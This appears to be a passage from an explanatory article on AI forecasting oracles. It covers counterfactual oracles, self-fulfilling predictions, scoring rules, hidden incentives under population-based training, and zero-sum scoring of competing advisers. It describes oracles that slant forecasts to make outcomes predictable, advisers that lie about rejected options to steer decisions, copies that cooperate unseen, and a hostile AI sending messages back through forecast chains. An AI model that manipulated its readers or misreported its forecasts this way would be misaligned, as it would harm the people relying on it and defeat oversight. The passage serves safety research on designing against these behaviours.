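Applying their own formula shows how much a replacement oracle distorts the first one's answer. Without a forecast, the company makes its baseline of 6. If a replacement is always available, people read its answer of 6 when the first oracle's answer is hidden, and the company makes 7.8. The first oracle therefore learns to predict 7.8, but when people read that prediction, the company makes 8.88. Adding a third oracle behind the second raises the first one's answer to 8.88, and a long enough chain of replacements would raise it to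 10.5, the self-confirming prediction.

The same thing can happen by accident. A commenter on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* pointed out that several groups might each build a counterfactual oracle to forecast the same market. Suppose five banks do this, and each independently leaves a random 1% of its oracle's answers unread. When one bank's answer goes unread, there is a 96% chance that the other four banks are all reading theirs. Each oracle then learns from a market that the other forecasts have already moved. The banks could avoid this by sharing one random draw, so that all five answers go unread together, but rivals would have to agree to it.

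Evan Hubinger's contest entry deliberately used repeated consultation. After an erasure, a person would answer the original question with help from the oracle on smaller questions, and a program would compare the person's answer with the oracle's sealed answer. Dai worried that the oracle might slant its replies to the smaller questions to make the person's final answer easier to predict. Christiano replied that an oracle rewarded separately for each reply would have no reason to do so. He added that an oracle that did care about its other scores would be dangerous under any arrangement, because it could also use one answer to get easier questions later.

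In the contest's most disturbing entry, a participant called cousin_it proposed promising that, after an erasure, you will wait a week and then write the most useful message you can to your past self. You ask the oracle to predict that message, which might contain scientific results or the locations of disasters. But if a hostile AI takes power during that week, it will write the message instead. The oracle, despite having no hostile aims, will accurately predict the AI's message and deliver it to people who still have a week to prevent the takeover.

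Overlapping forecasts make this much worse. If you consult a new oracle every day about the week ahead, the person writing Sunday's message has already read Saturday's forecast, which covers the following week, and can pass on its contents. That forecast could contain material from a later one, so a message might travel back from decades ahead, one week at a time. Armstrong awarded $150 for identifying this "bucket chain" flaw.

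The discussion on *Contest* produced a partial remedy. After an erasure, everyone stops using oracles until the erased forecast's period has ended, and an insurance scheme compensates the customers. This breaks the chain, although a hostile AI that took over within a single week could still send its message back. Another commenter noted that the AI might not make the effort to influence a world other than its own, one in which no erasure had occurred. The remedy also requires every oracle owner in the world to stop at once, which seems hard to achieve when they have just lost a forecast they paid for.

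### Incentive without ability

*Understanding Agent Incentives* analyses the design with a *causal influence diagram*, which has nodes for the question, the answer, the state of the world and the reward, and an arrow wherever one affects another. The oracle has an incentive to influence the world if arrows lead from the world to the reward, and the ability to do so if arrows lead from the answer to the world. An ordinary oracle has both, since people act on its answer and the outcome then determines its score.

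The random draw ensures that the oracle never has both an incentive to influence the world through its answer and the ability to do so. When people read the answer, the reward is zero whatever happens, so no causal arrow leads to the reward. When nobody reads the answer, the reward depends on the world, but no causal arrow leads from the answer to the world.

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, drew the same idea as one diagram containing two copies of the world. People read the answer in the actual world but not in the other copy, and the reward depends only on what happens in that other copy. Both papers describe the same incentive, but the random draw is a procedure engineers could carry out, while the diagram shows the goal they hope that procedure will produce.

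*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) later refined this analysis by defining an *instrumental control incentive*, which an agent has over something only if it can raise its own score by influencing that thing. This definition combines incentive and ability in one test, and under it a counterfactual oracle has no such incentive over the world in either case.

These conclusions depend on the diagram being accurate. It has no arrow for an answer that hacks the scoring machine, or for a second oracle that the operators consult after an erasure, so the analysis can't reveal either problem. *Understanding Agent Incentives* also acknowledges that its method assumes perfectly rational agents that follow *causal decision theory*, meaning they consider only the effects their own choice causes.

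Copies of a counterfactual oracle, like copies of a reset oracle, might instead cooperate without communicating, which no arrow in the diagram represents. An oracle gets no score for an answer people read, so it loses nothing by using that answer to make the world more predictable for a copy whose answer will go unread. But the oracle can't predict whether its answer will be erased, and a slanted answer would lose it points whenever it was. Cooperation would raise its score only if the help it received gained it more points than it lost by slanting its answers.

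### Erasing the answer only in the oracle's model

Each real erasure withholds an answer, which could be a warning people need. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposes an oracle that doesn't need real erasures. It learns how the real world works and then builds a second model, the *planning world*, in which the people looking at its screen always see a blank. It works out which answer would best predict events in the planning world and displays that answer in the real world, where people can always read it.

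Holtman's oracle reaches the same kind of answer as Armstrong and O'Rourke's, but it has to learn it from different evidence. The screen is always blank in the planning world, so the oracle has to predict what happens there from real-world records that include no blank screens. Suppose its records for the company with a baseline of 6 show a profit of 7.2 after a forecast of 5, and 8.4 after a forecast of 7. If investors had read nothing, the profit would have stayed at 6. The oracle would get 4.2 instead if it took the obvious approach of drawing a straight line through these results and extending it to a forecast of zero, because that treats a blank screen as a forecast of zero.

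A few real erasures would expose the mistake. Holtman describes Armstrong and O'Rourke's erasures as a form of exploration, in which a system occasionally does something unusual to see what happens. He also suggests an easier source of evidence, the many past days when the oracle answered questions about something else. For anyone interested in this company, an answer about next month's rainfall is as uninformative as a blank screen. That would work for a company the oracle seldom discusses, but less well for one whose investors expect a forecast every morning and worry when none appears.

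Holtman's version has the same problem with substitutes. If the people in the planning world respond to a blank screen by consulting another oracle, the answers again become hard to interpret.

### A forecast of the wrong world

Some current proposals write the erasure into the question. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a "Scientist AI", a system meant to explain and predict without goals of its own. Its users could ask how likely an event is, assuming someone deletes the answer immediately. A second copy of the system would then check whether showing people the answer might cause harm, without altering the prediction.

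The assumption may contradict everything the system has learned. The probability of $A$ given $B$ is the probability of both divided by the probability of $B$, so it is undefined when $B$ has probability zero. If the training data imply that people always read the answers, deletion has probability zero, and any forecast that assumes deletion is as defensible as any other. Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle doesn't have this problem, because 1% of its answers actually go unread.

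In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) objects to the whole approach because anyone who asks a question intends to read the answer. He argues that the assumption that nobody will read it is therefore false, and that where the outcome depends on what the reader believes, the forecast "describes the wrong world". His example is a founder who asks how likely her company is to succeed, knowing that her investors will see the reply. A counterfactual oracle would estimate the company's chance of success as if the investors never saw it.

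The false assumption is harmless for the city expecting a heatwave, because officials want to know what will happen if they do nothing. It is also harmless for a private investor, whose purchases barely move the price. But a forecast based on that assumption is no use to the founder, who wants to know how the company will do once everyone has read the forecast. Several different forecasts might each come true if people read them.

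## A forecaster whose published predictions change the outcome

The newspaper that forecasts a bank run has the same problem as the founder, and Oesterheld and colleagues give it exact numbers. If the newspaper publishes a probability $p$, the chance of a run becomes

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

The last term is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so these three forecasts are fixed points. Almost any other forecast is wrong once people have read it. If the forecaster publishes 30%, a run happens 24.6% of the time, and if it publishes 80%, a run happens 82.1% of the time.

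Machine-learning researchers call this *performative prediction*, meaning a prediction that changes the probability of what it predicts. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, trace "performative" to the philosophy of language, where saying "I apologise" performs an apology instead of describing one. The sociologist Robert Merton had already coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, illustrating it with an imaginary run on a bank (*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, 2009). Predictions can also defeat themselves. If a navigation app tells thousands of drivers leaving a concert that a side road is clear, they will fill it. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, considers how likely a forecaster with great influence on the market is to defeat its own predictions in this way.

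In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting could not work, because any forecast with enough authority and readers would change the economy it described. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain in *Performative Prediction* how Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon answered him in 1954. If a small change in the forecast always causes only a small change in the outcome, at least one public forecast must be accurate. At a forecast of 0% the true chance can't be lower than the forecast, and at 100% it can't be higher, so the two must be equal at some forecast from 0% to 100%. There may be more than one such forecast, though, and a forecaster who wants a high score may not publish any of them.

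### Why the best-scoring forecast is usually inaccurate

Oesterheld and colleagues use a quadratic score, which for a yes-or-no event equals 1 minus twice the expected squared error. For the bank, it gives these results.

| Published forecast | Chance of a run afterwards | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
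| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

The forecasts of 10% and 90% earn the same score, but neither is the oracle's best choice. If it forecasts a 100% chance of a run, a run becomes 94.6% likely and the oracle scores 0.892, more than at any of the fixed points. An oracle that maximises this score would therefore exaggerate the risk, which would help to ruin the bank. Even if its owners allowed only forecasts below 50%, it would score best by publishing about 3% while expecting 8.2%.

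The reason is that changing the forecast has two effects on the score. For a yes-or-no event, the expected squared error changes with $p$ at the rate

$$2\,(p-f(p)) + f'(p)\,(1-2p)$$

where $f'(p)$ is how far the event moves when the forecast rises slightly. The term $2(p-f(p))$ measures what the oracle gains or loses in accuracy. The other term measures what it gains or loses by making the event more or less predictable. Oesterheld and colleagues derive the same split for any smooth scoring rule. If the best forecast lies strictly between 0% and 100%, the two terms must cancel, which gives

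$$p - f(p) = f'(p)\,(p-\tfrac12)$$

An accurate forecast makes the left side zero, so it can be the best one only if the right side is zero too. That happens only if a slightly different forecast wouldn't change the event's probability or if the forecast is exactly 50%.

Those are rare coincidences. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if $f$ is drawn at random from any sufficiently smooth distribution, the probability that the best forecast is a fixed point strictly between 0% and 100% is zero. Changing the scoring rule doesn't remove the problem, because for every strictly proper rule there are situations with a single fixed point in which another forecast scores better. Asking only questions with one harmless fixed point therefore doesn't guarantee safety, because an oracle that maximises its score may still report a different forecast.

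### How large the error can be

The size of the error depends on how much the forecast moves the event. Suppose a charity asks whether its appeal will reach its target, and each extra ten points in the published forecast raises the true chance by two points because donors like to back a success. The only fixed point, where the forecast equals the true chance, is 70%. But the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is about 77%, even though the true chance is then only 71%. The oracle gives up a little accuracy because the higher forecast makes the result slightly easier to predict.

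If $L$ is the most that the event ever moves for each point of change in the forecast, the formula above implies that the gap between the best forecast and the truth is at most $L/2$. For the charity $L$ is 0.2, so the oracle would never gain by being more than ten points out. The general bound in the 2023 paper is

$$\lVert p - f(p)\rVert \le \frac{L_f\,L_G}{\gamma}$$

Here $L_f$ measures how strongly the forecast influences the outcome, $L_G$ is how steeply the score for an honest forecast can change as the probability changes, and $\gamma$ reflects how heavily the rule penalises misreporting. If $L_f$ is below 1, there is only one fixed point, and the best forecast's distance from it is at most the bound divided by $1-L_f$.

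Squared error rewards extreme forecasts when the forecast strongly influences the event. If the event's probability rises linearly with the forecast, by more than half a point for each point, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is always 0% or 100%. If the charity's donors had a response of 0.6 and the same fixed point of 70%, the oracle would score best by forecasting a 100% chance of success, even though the true chance would then be 88%.

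Oesterheld and colleagues also ran simulations with five possible outcomes. They generated 1,000 random relationships between forecast and result, discarded 52 because the computation took more than two minutes, and found the best-scoring forecast for each of the rest. The average error, measured as the distance between the forecast probabilities and the actual ones, was 0.10. An oracle would have an error of that size if it put one outcome about seven percentage points too high and another seven points too low. They concluded that errors above 5 to 10% were common.

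These figures probably overstate what most forecasters could do. In the simulated worlds, an oracle could switch the world to a different, randomly chosen set of probabilities by announcing any one outcome as certain. Few real forecasts influence events that much. The results are more useful as a warning that the problem can occur outside carefully constructed examples. Even in the simulations with two outcomes, some errors were relatively large when the oracle had little influence.

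### A scoring rule that works for two outcomes

For yes-or-no questions, designers can make the error as small as they like by choosing an unusual proper scoring rule. Every such rule has the form

$$S(p,q) = G(p) + g(p)\,(q-p)$$

where $G$ is a curve that bends upwards and $g$ is its slope. With $g(p)=e^{Kp}$, the condition for the best forecast becomes $p-f(p)=f'(p)/K$, so the error is at most $L/K$. If each point of forecast moves the event by at most half a point, setting $K$ to 50 keeps the oracle within one point of the truth.

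This accuracy requires penalizing errors very unevenly. With $K$ at 50, the penalty for a small error is about 4,000 times as large when the true probability is two-thirds as when it is 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near one probability and a few cents near another. A model trained under such a rule might become much worse at forecasting events with probabilities near 50%. The researchers also prove that every rule offering this kind of guarantee has penalties that vary enormously, so a different formula wouldn't avoid the problem.

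The rule also gives the oracle a strong reason to prefer one fixed point over another. Honest forecasts of higher probabilities score better, so the oracle would report roughly 90% and the bank would probably fail. Designers could use the mirror image, $g(p)=-e^{-Kp}$, which favours the lowest fixed point and would save the bank. But that builds a preference about outcomes into a rule meant to measure accuracy. If someone asked whether the charity's appeal would succeed, the same rule would favour the fixed point with the lowest chance of success.

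For questions with three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Suppose the bank may survive, fail or find a buyer. The oracle might move some probability from "fail" to "find a buyer" if the penalty for that misreport is light. Depositors who read this forecast leave their money in, which makes survival nearly certain and raises the oracle's expected score. To prevent this, the penalty for misreporting in any direction would have to be large compared with the gain from a more predictable outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that designers can't achieve that for every possible $f$. When the oracle's influence is weak, the smallest error they can guarantee shrinks only in proportion to that influence.

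### Accuracy without an incentive to influence

People might want an oracle's forecasts to be accurate after publication and might also want it not to try to influence events. An oracle can meet one of these goals without meeting the other. One that maximises the quadratic score meets neither, because it forecasts 100% for the effect that forecast will have, and the true figure is 94.6%. With the exponential rule, its forecast is nearly accurate, but it still chooses what happens to the bank. A counterfactual oracle doesn't try to influence its readers, but its forecast may be badly wrong once they have read it.

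Repeated retraining can produce accurate forecasts without giving the oracle a reason to prefer one outcome. For example, the newspaper could cover a long series of similar banks, publishing one forecast for a large group of them, counting how many suffer a run, and using that proportion as its forecast for the next group. In symbols, $p_{t+1}=f(p_t)$. If the forecast starts at 50%, it falls to 47.6%, 44.6% and then 41%, and reaches 11.6% by the tenth round. If it starts at 70%, it climbs to 88% by the tenth round. The forecast settles at 10% or 90%, where it matches the proportion of banks that suffer a run.

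A forecast of 60% would also match the result, but the process settles there only if it starts there. Near 60%, each one-point change in the forecast changes the event's probability by more than a point, so any small error grows. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a general condition under which retraining always reaches the same fixed point. For a single probability and squared error, the condition is that the event's probability must always change by less than the forecast does. The bank example doesn't meet this condition, so whether most of the banks survive depends on the newspaper's first forecast.

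A *stop-gradient* has a similar effect within a single training run. Neural networks usually learn in small steps, each in the direction that reduces their error. A stop-gradient is an instruction to treat a quantity as fixed when calculating that direction. If developers apply it to $f(p)$, the calculation drops the term for influence and keeps only $2(p-f(p))$. Training then moves the forecast towards the current value of $f(p)$ and stops only where the two are equal.

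Treutlein and Hudson, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, point out that one common training method removes the incentive to influence the event without anyone planning it. The oracle publishes a forecast, the bank fails or survives, and the program moves the forecast towards what happened without calculating how a different forecast would have changed the event. If developers instead try out many forecasts and reinforce the ones that score best, as in some kinds of reinforcement learning, the incentive returns.

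Treutlein and Hudson also describe the process as a game between two parts of an oracle. One part chooses a forecast to match the oracle's current belief, and the other updates the belief to account for the forecast's effect. If the two disagree, at least one can do better by changing, so the game can settle only at a fixed point. But if the forecasting part can predict how the belief will respond, it can choose the forecast that leads to the best score, which in the bank example is again 100%. The arrangement's safety therefore depends on whether the forecasting part treats the belief as fixed, which outsiders might find hard to check in a trained network.

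A prediction market, in which people bet on events, can also get close to a fixed point if each trader is too small to move the price much. No trader then gains by bidding the price up to change the event, and the price ends up near the true probability.

### Accurate forecasts of bad outcomes

Publishing an accurate forecast may still do great harm. *Why all self-fulfilling prophecies matter* (Mayli M., 2021) describes an unconscious patient, Chris, whose brain tests predict a poor outcome. His doctors withdraw life support because of that prediction, and he dies. The prediction comes true even if he could have recovered, and his death goes into the records as another success for the tests.

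Checking the forecaster's record would not reveal this kind of mistake. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare fixed points to echo chambers, because data collected at a fixed point never contradict the forecast that helped produce them. A newspaper that kept forecasting 90% could be accurate for years without learning that most of the banks would have survived if it had forecast 10%.

Removing the oracle's explicit reward wouldn't solve the problem either. In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, Armstrong (2019) considers a simpler system that predicts the next observation in a series. If people see the prediction before the event, the system still searches for a self-confirming prediction. Armstrong again proposes having the system predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer.

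The bank has only three fixed points, all easy to understand. An oracle that writes whole paragraphs could have far more. Asked what a minister will announce next month, it might describe a policy she had never considered, with arguments good enough to persuade her to adopt it. Whether an oracle would produce such an answer depends on how reliably strange predictions confirm themselves compared with dull ones, and on whether the oracle evaluates strange predictions at all. A system that only makes small adjustments to ordinary forecasts might never reach them.

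Heitzig gives the example of a founder who wants a forecast that accounts for her investors' reactions. He finds influence itself acceptable, because people consult an oracle in order to be influenced by what they learn. He sees the danger in letting the oracle choose among several self-consistent answers, since that choice is a form of agency, and proposes an oracle that reports a set of values instead. In the bank example, this would at least warn readers that more than one future was possible, but depositors would also react to the set, and someone would have to account for that reaction.

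### The Predict-O-Matic

A system can come to make self-confirming predictions even if no part of it searches for them. *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a story the researcher Abram Demski published in October 2019, is about an imaginary machine that predicts the future and the worry that its predictions might come true because it made them.

Suppose a man asks such a machine every morning how he will spend the evening. On his own, he is equally likely to go running or stay at home, but when the machine predicts a run, he usually remembers his shoes and goes. Predictions of a run therefore come true more often, and retraining makes the machine repeat them. His evenings become more regular and easier to predict, until after a few months he runs every night and the machine is always right. Although each update only moved the predictions towards what he had been doing, the process reached a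 fixed point, where predicting a run leads him to run and retraining no longer changes the prediction.

This process is slow, and people might notice it. A more capable machine could foresee where the process was heading and predict nightly runs from the start.

Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, asked whether a machine without any concept of itself would avoid the problem. A "dualist" machine treats its own reasoning as separate from the physical world, so it wouldn't account for the effects of its answers. Maxwell offered the prize for an explanation of how it might still go wrong. The machine might learn from the news that some system's forecasts nearly always come true, then work out what that system would forecast and give the same answer, without identifying the system as itself. Removing the machine's self-knowledge makes deliberate influence less likely,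 but self-confirming predictions could still occur.

### How training could produce the behaviour

An oracle that learns only from old records gains nothing by influencing events, because the events in those records are already over. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists four ways it might still come to influence events.

A model might learn to search through possible answers and choose the one with the highest expected score. For the bank, a model that searched well enough would calculate that a forecast of 100% has the highest expected score, even if it had never published a forecast before.

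Developers or customers might also select models by their results, which could favor self-fulfilling forecasts even if nobody rewards influence directly. For example, if readers keep subscribing to whichever newspaper has the best record, the newspapers that survive may include some whose forecasts came true because so many people acted on them.

A model might also keep a habit from training in a setting where that habit has new effects. On historical data, a model that reports what it believes gives the same answers as one that reports whatever will score best, so training could produce either habit. The two habits lead to different answers once the model's forecasts affect the outcome.

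Finally, Hudson raises the possibility that developers might build powerful models by some process other than gradual updates. The argument that ordinary training drops the influence term would then not apply.

These are possible routes, and Hudson doesn't estimate how likely each one is. Researchers have tested the one involving selection directly.

### Experiments on hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive "hidden" if a learning program behaves as though it weren't there. They built simple tests to find which training methods reveal such incentives.

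In one test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero. The best honest prediction is zero for each. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first loses all its randomness on the next step, which makes it easy to predict. If both numbers have a variance of 1, honest predictions have an expected squared error of 2 per step. Always predicting slightly more than 0.5 for the second number reduces that error to about 1.25.

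Programs trained in the ordinary way passed the test. They learned to predict zero, because each adjustment depended only on the error at that step. Without changing how they scored predictions, the researchers then added *population-based training*, in which many copies learn side by side. At regular intervals, the method replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and slightly alters settings such as how fast they learn. With large populations, the programs often learned to predict more than 0.5. A copy that happened to make the higher prediction had an easier next step, so it scored better when the method chose which copies to keep.

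The other test was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous move. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a full point on the next step. The researchers set the program to maximize only its score on the current step, so it should always defect. Again, programs trained the ordinary way did so, but those produced by population-based training often cooperated.

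Q-learning, in which a program keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings, failed without any selection between copies. In three of five runs, the program kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time. When a program usually repeats its last move, most of its cooperation follows cooperation, which earns 0, and most of its defection follows defection, which earns −0.5. Its estimate for cooperation was therefore almost as high as its estimate for defection. A designer can't assume that a program will act as if it plans only one step ahead just because its planning horizon is set to a single step.

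Krueger and colleagues tried to fix this with *context swapping*, which moves each program to a different copy of the environment after every step. A program that makes the next step easier then helps whichever program takes its place. Swapping reduced failures in both tests to near the level of ordinary training, although cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time in one setting with ten programs.

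The remedy didn't work in a more realistic simulation. A recommender chose which type of article to show simulated users, and showing an article increased their interest in similar ones. Users who disliked what they saw visited less often. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also changed users' interests more and drove some types of user away faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type was left. The extra changes appeared only in recommenders more than 60% accurate, which suggests that a program has to be fairly good at its task before it can benefit from changing its users.

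The researchers built the influence on users into the simulation, so it doesn't show how easily real recommenders change people. The unit tests are far simpler than real forecasting tasks, with a single obvious move that makes the future easier to predict. But they show that a training procedure can bring out an incentive that isn't apparent from the scoring rule alone. Developers who check only the rule could miss it, especially if they train many versions of a model and keep the ones that perform best in use.

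A finished language model is harder to test in this way. *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS* proposes giving one the prisoner's dilemma test, but points out that the test was designed for learning methods. Someone would have to tell the language model what its goal was. Even then, a model that cooperated might only be imitating the people in its training data, many of whom would cooperate.

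### Forecasts already in use

The evidence from real forecasting systems is less clear than the theory. Kehrenberg and colleagues' 2026 survey describes school districts in the United States that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. If a pupil given a 40% chance of graduating does graduate, the forecast may have been too low, or the help may have worked. The survey also describes a bank that charges higher interest to customers it considers likely to default, which makes default more likely. These examples show how forecasts change outcomes, but they don't measure the size of the effect.

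Measuring the effect requires knowing what would have happened after a different forecast, and ordinary records don't include that. A school could find out by withholding some forecasts at random, as in the hospital holdout scheme, but some pupils would then miss help they needed.

Krueger and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which a model trained on medical records rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. These patients had done well because doctors had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed less care, it would have withdrawn the treatment that had kept their risk low.

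Sometimes no accurate forecast exists. Hudson imagines an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the true risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. A forecast of 90% leads to extra care, so only 20% of these patients die. After retraining, the model forecasts 20%, the unit withholds the care, and 90% die. The theorem from 1954 doesn't apply because a tiny change in the forecast at the threshold causes a huge change in the outcome, and retraining can alternate between the two forecasts indefinitely. A model that maximised its score would instead settle on exactly 70%, the closest it can get to 90% without triggering the extra care, and 90% of these patients would die.

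## An adviser that predicts the result of each option

The intensive-care forecast fails because the unit reacts to it. The unit could instead ask how likely the patient is to die with extra care and how likely without it. Each answer is a *conditional prediction*, a forecast of what would happen if the unit took a given action. Deciding to give extra care can't invalidate the first forecast, because that forecast was made for a patient who gets it.

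A counterfactual oracle answers one conditional question, about what happens if nobody reads the forecast. Conditional predictions let people ask about the actions they are considering. However, they remove the forecast's influence only if the forecast can affect the outcome through the reader's own action and in no other way. Hudson assumes this, which is reasonable for a private report to a hospital, but not for a newspaper forecast that thousands of depositors read, or for the founder whose investors see the reply.

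### How the adviser can steer the choice

People take only one of the options they ask about. They never find out what the others would have led to, so they can't score those forecasts. An adviser can therefore lie about an option without penalty, provided the lie ensures that nobody takes it.

Othman and Sandholm gave a simple example in 2010, which Hudson retells. A manager wants a project to succeed and can run it in two ways. Option 1 succeeds 50% of the time and option 2 succeeds 25% of the time. The manager takes whichever option has the higher forecast, and the adviser's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If the adviser is honest, the manager takes option 1 and the adviser's expected score is

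$$0.5\ln 0.5 + 0.5\ln 0.5 = -0.693$$

If the adviser says 20% for option 1 and tells the truth about option 2, the manager takes option 2, and the expected score is

$$0.25\ln 0.25 + 0.75\ln 0.75 = -0.562$$

The lie halves the project's chance of success and raises the adviser's score. Nobody can detect the lie from the adviser's record, because option 2 succeeds exactly as often as the adviser predicted.

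Othman and Sandholm proved that if a decision-maker always takes the option that looks best, no *symmetric* scoring rule can make a single adviser reliably lead them to the best one. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so a correct forecast of failure gets the same score as an equally confident, correct forecast of success. Such rules are convenient because designers don't have to specify how much each outcome is worth.

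With two outcomes, the reason takes one line. Let $G(q)$ be the expected score for honestly reporting a probability $q$. Strictly proper rules make this curve bend upwards, and symmetry makes $G(0.25)$ equal to $G(0.75)$, so

$$G(0.5) < \tfrac12 G(0.25) + \tfrac12 G(0.75) = G(0.25)$$

Every such rule therefore pays more for an honest forecast of the 25% option than for one of the 50% option.

The adviser is biased towards predictable results, whether good or bad. If option 1 succeeded 95% of the time, it would be both better and easier to predict, so the adviser would have no reason to lie. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, gives an extreme case in which the best action leads to one of $m$ equally likely outcomes and another action is certain to lead to a bad outcome. Under a quadratic score, an honest adviser scores $1/m$ if people take the best action and 1 if they take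 the bad one. With ten possible outcomes, the adviser scores ten times as high by recommending the bad action.

In the intensive-care example, an accurate forecast scores −0.325 on average under the log score if the unit withholds extra care and −0.500 if the unit provides it. The adviser gets its highest average score by truthfully reporting a 90% risk of death without extra care and falsely reporting a higher risk with extra care. The unit then withholds extra care, and 90% of these patients die, as they did with the single forecast.

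### Two predictors whose scores cancel

Hudson's remedy is to put the same questions to two or more predictors and score them against one another. If there are $n$ predictors and people take option $a$, predictor $i$ earns

$$S_i = s(p_{i,a},q_a) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} s(p_{j,a},q_a)$$

Here $s$ is an ordinary symmetric, strictly proper score, $p_{i,a}$ is predictor $i$'s forecast for option $a$, and $q_a$ gives the true probabilities. With two predictors, each earns its own score minus the other's, so their results always add up to zero. An easily predicted option raises both ordinary scores equally, so the subtraction cancels the gain. For the same reason, neither predictor gains by making the world harder to predict.

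The decision-maker also needs a rule for when the predictors disagree. They use the most favorable forecast for each option, then choose the option that looks best. The manager's project shows why this works. In this table, both predictors give truthful forecasts for option 2.

| First predictor on option 1 | Second predictor on option 1 | Option taken | First predictor's expected score | Second predictor's expected score |
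|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (true) | 50% (true) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 50% (true) | 1 | −0.223 | +0.223 |
| 20% | 20% | 2 | 0 | 0 |

If only one predictor lies, the manager's choice doesn't change and that predictor loses points. If both lie, the manager picks the worse option, but either predictor could gain 0.223 points by telling the truth instead.

Hudson proves that this works for any number of options and outcomes, as long as every predictor knows the true probabilities. The proof concerns *equilibria*, sets of forecasts in which no predictor can do better by changing only its own forecast.

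1. In equilibrium, every predictor expects a score of exactly zero. A predictor that tells the truth about every option does at least as well as its rivals on whichever one people take, so it can always secure zero or more. Because the scores add up to zero, none can expect more than that.
2. No forecast makes any option look better than the best option really is. If one did, people would take an overrated option. Another predictor could then tell the truth about that option without changing the choice, because people act on the most favourable forecast. It would beat the predictor that overrated the option and earn more than zero, contradicting the first step.
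3. No forecast makes the best option look worse than it is. If one did, another predictor could tell the truth about it. Nothing else would look better, so people would take that option, and the truthful predictor would again earn more than zero.

People therefore take the best option and have an accurate forecast of its result. In the intensive-care unit, they would provide the extra care and expect 20% of the patients to die.

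Forecasts for the rejected options may still be wrong. A predictor can't improve its score by misstating them, but its score doesn't suffer either unless the error is large enough for a rival to exploit. The rival could overrate a rejected option just enough to make people take it, then score better because its own forecast was less wrong. In the manager's case, the rival would have to put option 2 slightly above 50%. If option 2 really succeeds 25% of the time, this works under the log score only when the other predictor has put it below about 8%, so a rival couldn't exploit a forecast of 10%. Under squared error, it couldn't exploit even a forecast of 0%.

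Hudson also describes a decision rule that makes honesty about every option the only equilibrium. Whenever the predictors disagree about an option, people take it, which exposes the error. The rule is impractical because people would have to consider taking a terrible option if two predictors differed on it by even a tenth of a percentage point.

### Why honesty needs a deliberate design

Hudson proves that, among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum scores of this form can both guarantee an honest forecast for the chosen option and lead people to the option they prefer. Designers can still add a term to each predictor's score that depends only on the other predictors' forecasts, since the predictor can't change that term.

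Using several advisers is therefore not enough if each is scored on its own accuracy. With two advisers, both earn −0.562 when the manager takes option 2 and −0.693 when the manager takes option 1, so if both understate option 1, neither gains by correcting the other. Any further adviser scored the same way would also benefit from the lie.

Developers normally score a model on its own accuracy. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident, and that developers have to build the zero-sum score on purpose. A model with an ordinary accuracy score may still be honest, but developers can't rely on that score to keep it honest if it starts choosing forecasts for their effects.

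### Searching through many options

A predictor can still have some influence on the result when the options are vague. Hudson imagines a diner who asks how much she would enjoy lunch at each nearby restaurant but doesn't say what she would order. The predictor could forecast that she won't enjoy lunch at one of them, which might lead her to order something cheap there and make the forecast come true. She could prevent this by asking about each dish separately, but she would then have far more options to compare.

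She can choose among 1,024 dishes without comparing every pair. She splits them into two halves and asks how lunch would turn out if she eventually chose from each half. She keeps the half with the better forecast and splits it again. After ten rounds, one dish is left. The predictors can predict the later rounds, so an honest forecast for a half is a forecast for the best dish in it. Hudson proves that the predictors still have an incentive to be honest, even though each answer affects which questions come next.

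As a shortcut, the diner can first ask a predictor with an ordinary accuracy score which dish she will end up choosing. She then asks the competing predictors to compare that dish with the rest of the menu as a group. If the first prediction was right, this single comparison confirms it.

Both methods reduce the number of comparisons by making each forecast harder. To forecast how lunch would go if she chose from 1,023 dishes, a predictor has to work out which dish she would like best. Hudson's proof assumes that predictors can do this, just as it assumes that they know the true probabilities.

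### A simulated test

Hudson tested zero-sum scoring in a small simulated world with eight possible actions, eight possible outcomes and eight numbers describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network determined how likely each outcome was after each action. A simulated user with random preferences usually chose an action that looked good based on the forecasts, but every action had some chance of being chosen. The training calculation included each forecast's effect on the user's choice, so ordinary training directly rewarded manipulation.

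Ordinary training produced the models that were most accurate on the actions the user took. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's benefit stopped growing when it fell. The problem reinforced itself, because the worse a model's forecast for an action was, the more training pushed the model to steer the user away from that action. A developer who checked only the forecasts for actions the user took would have picked one of these models as the best.

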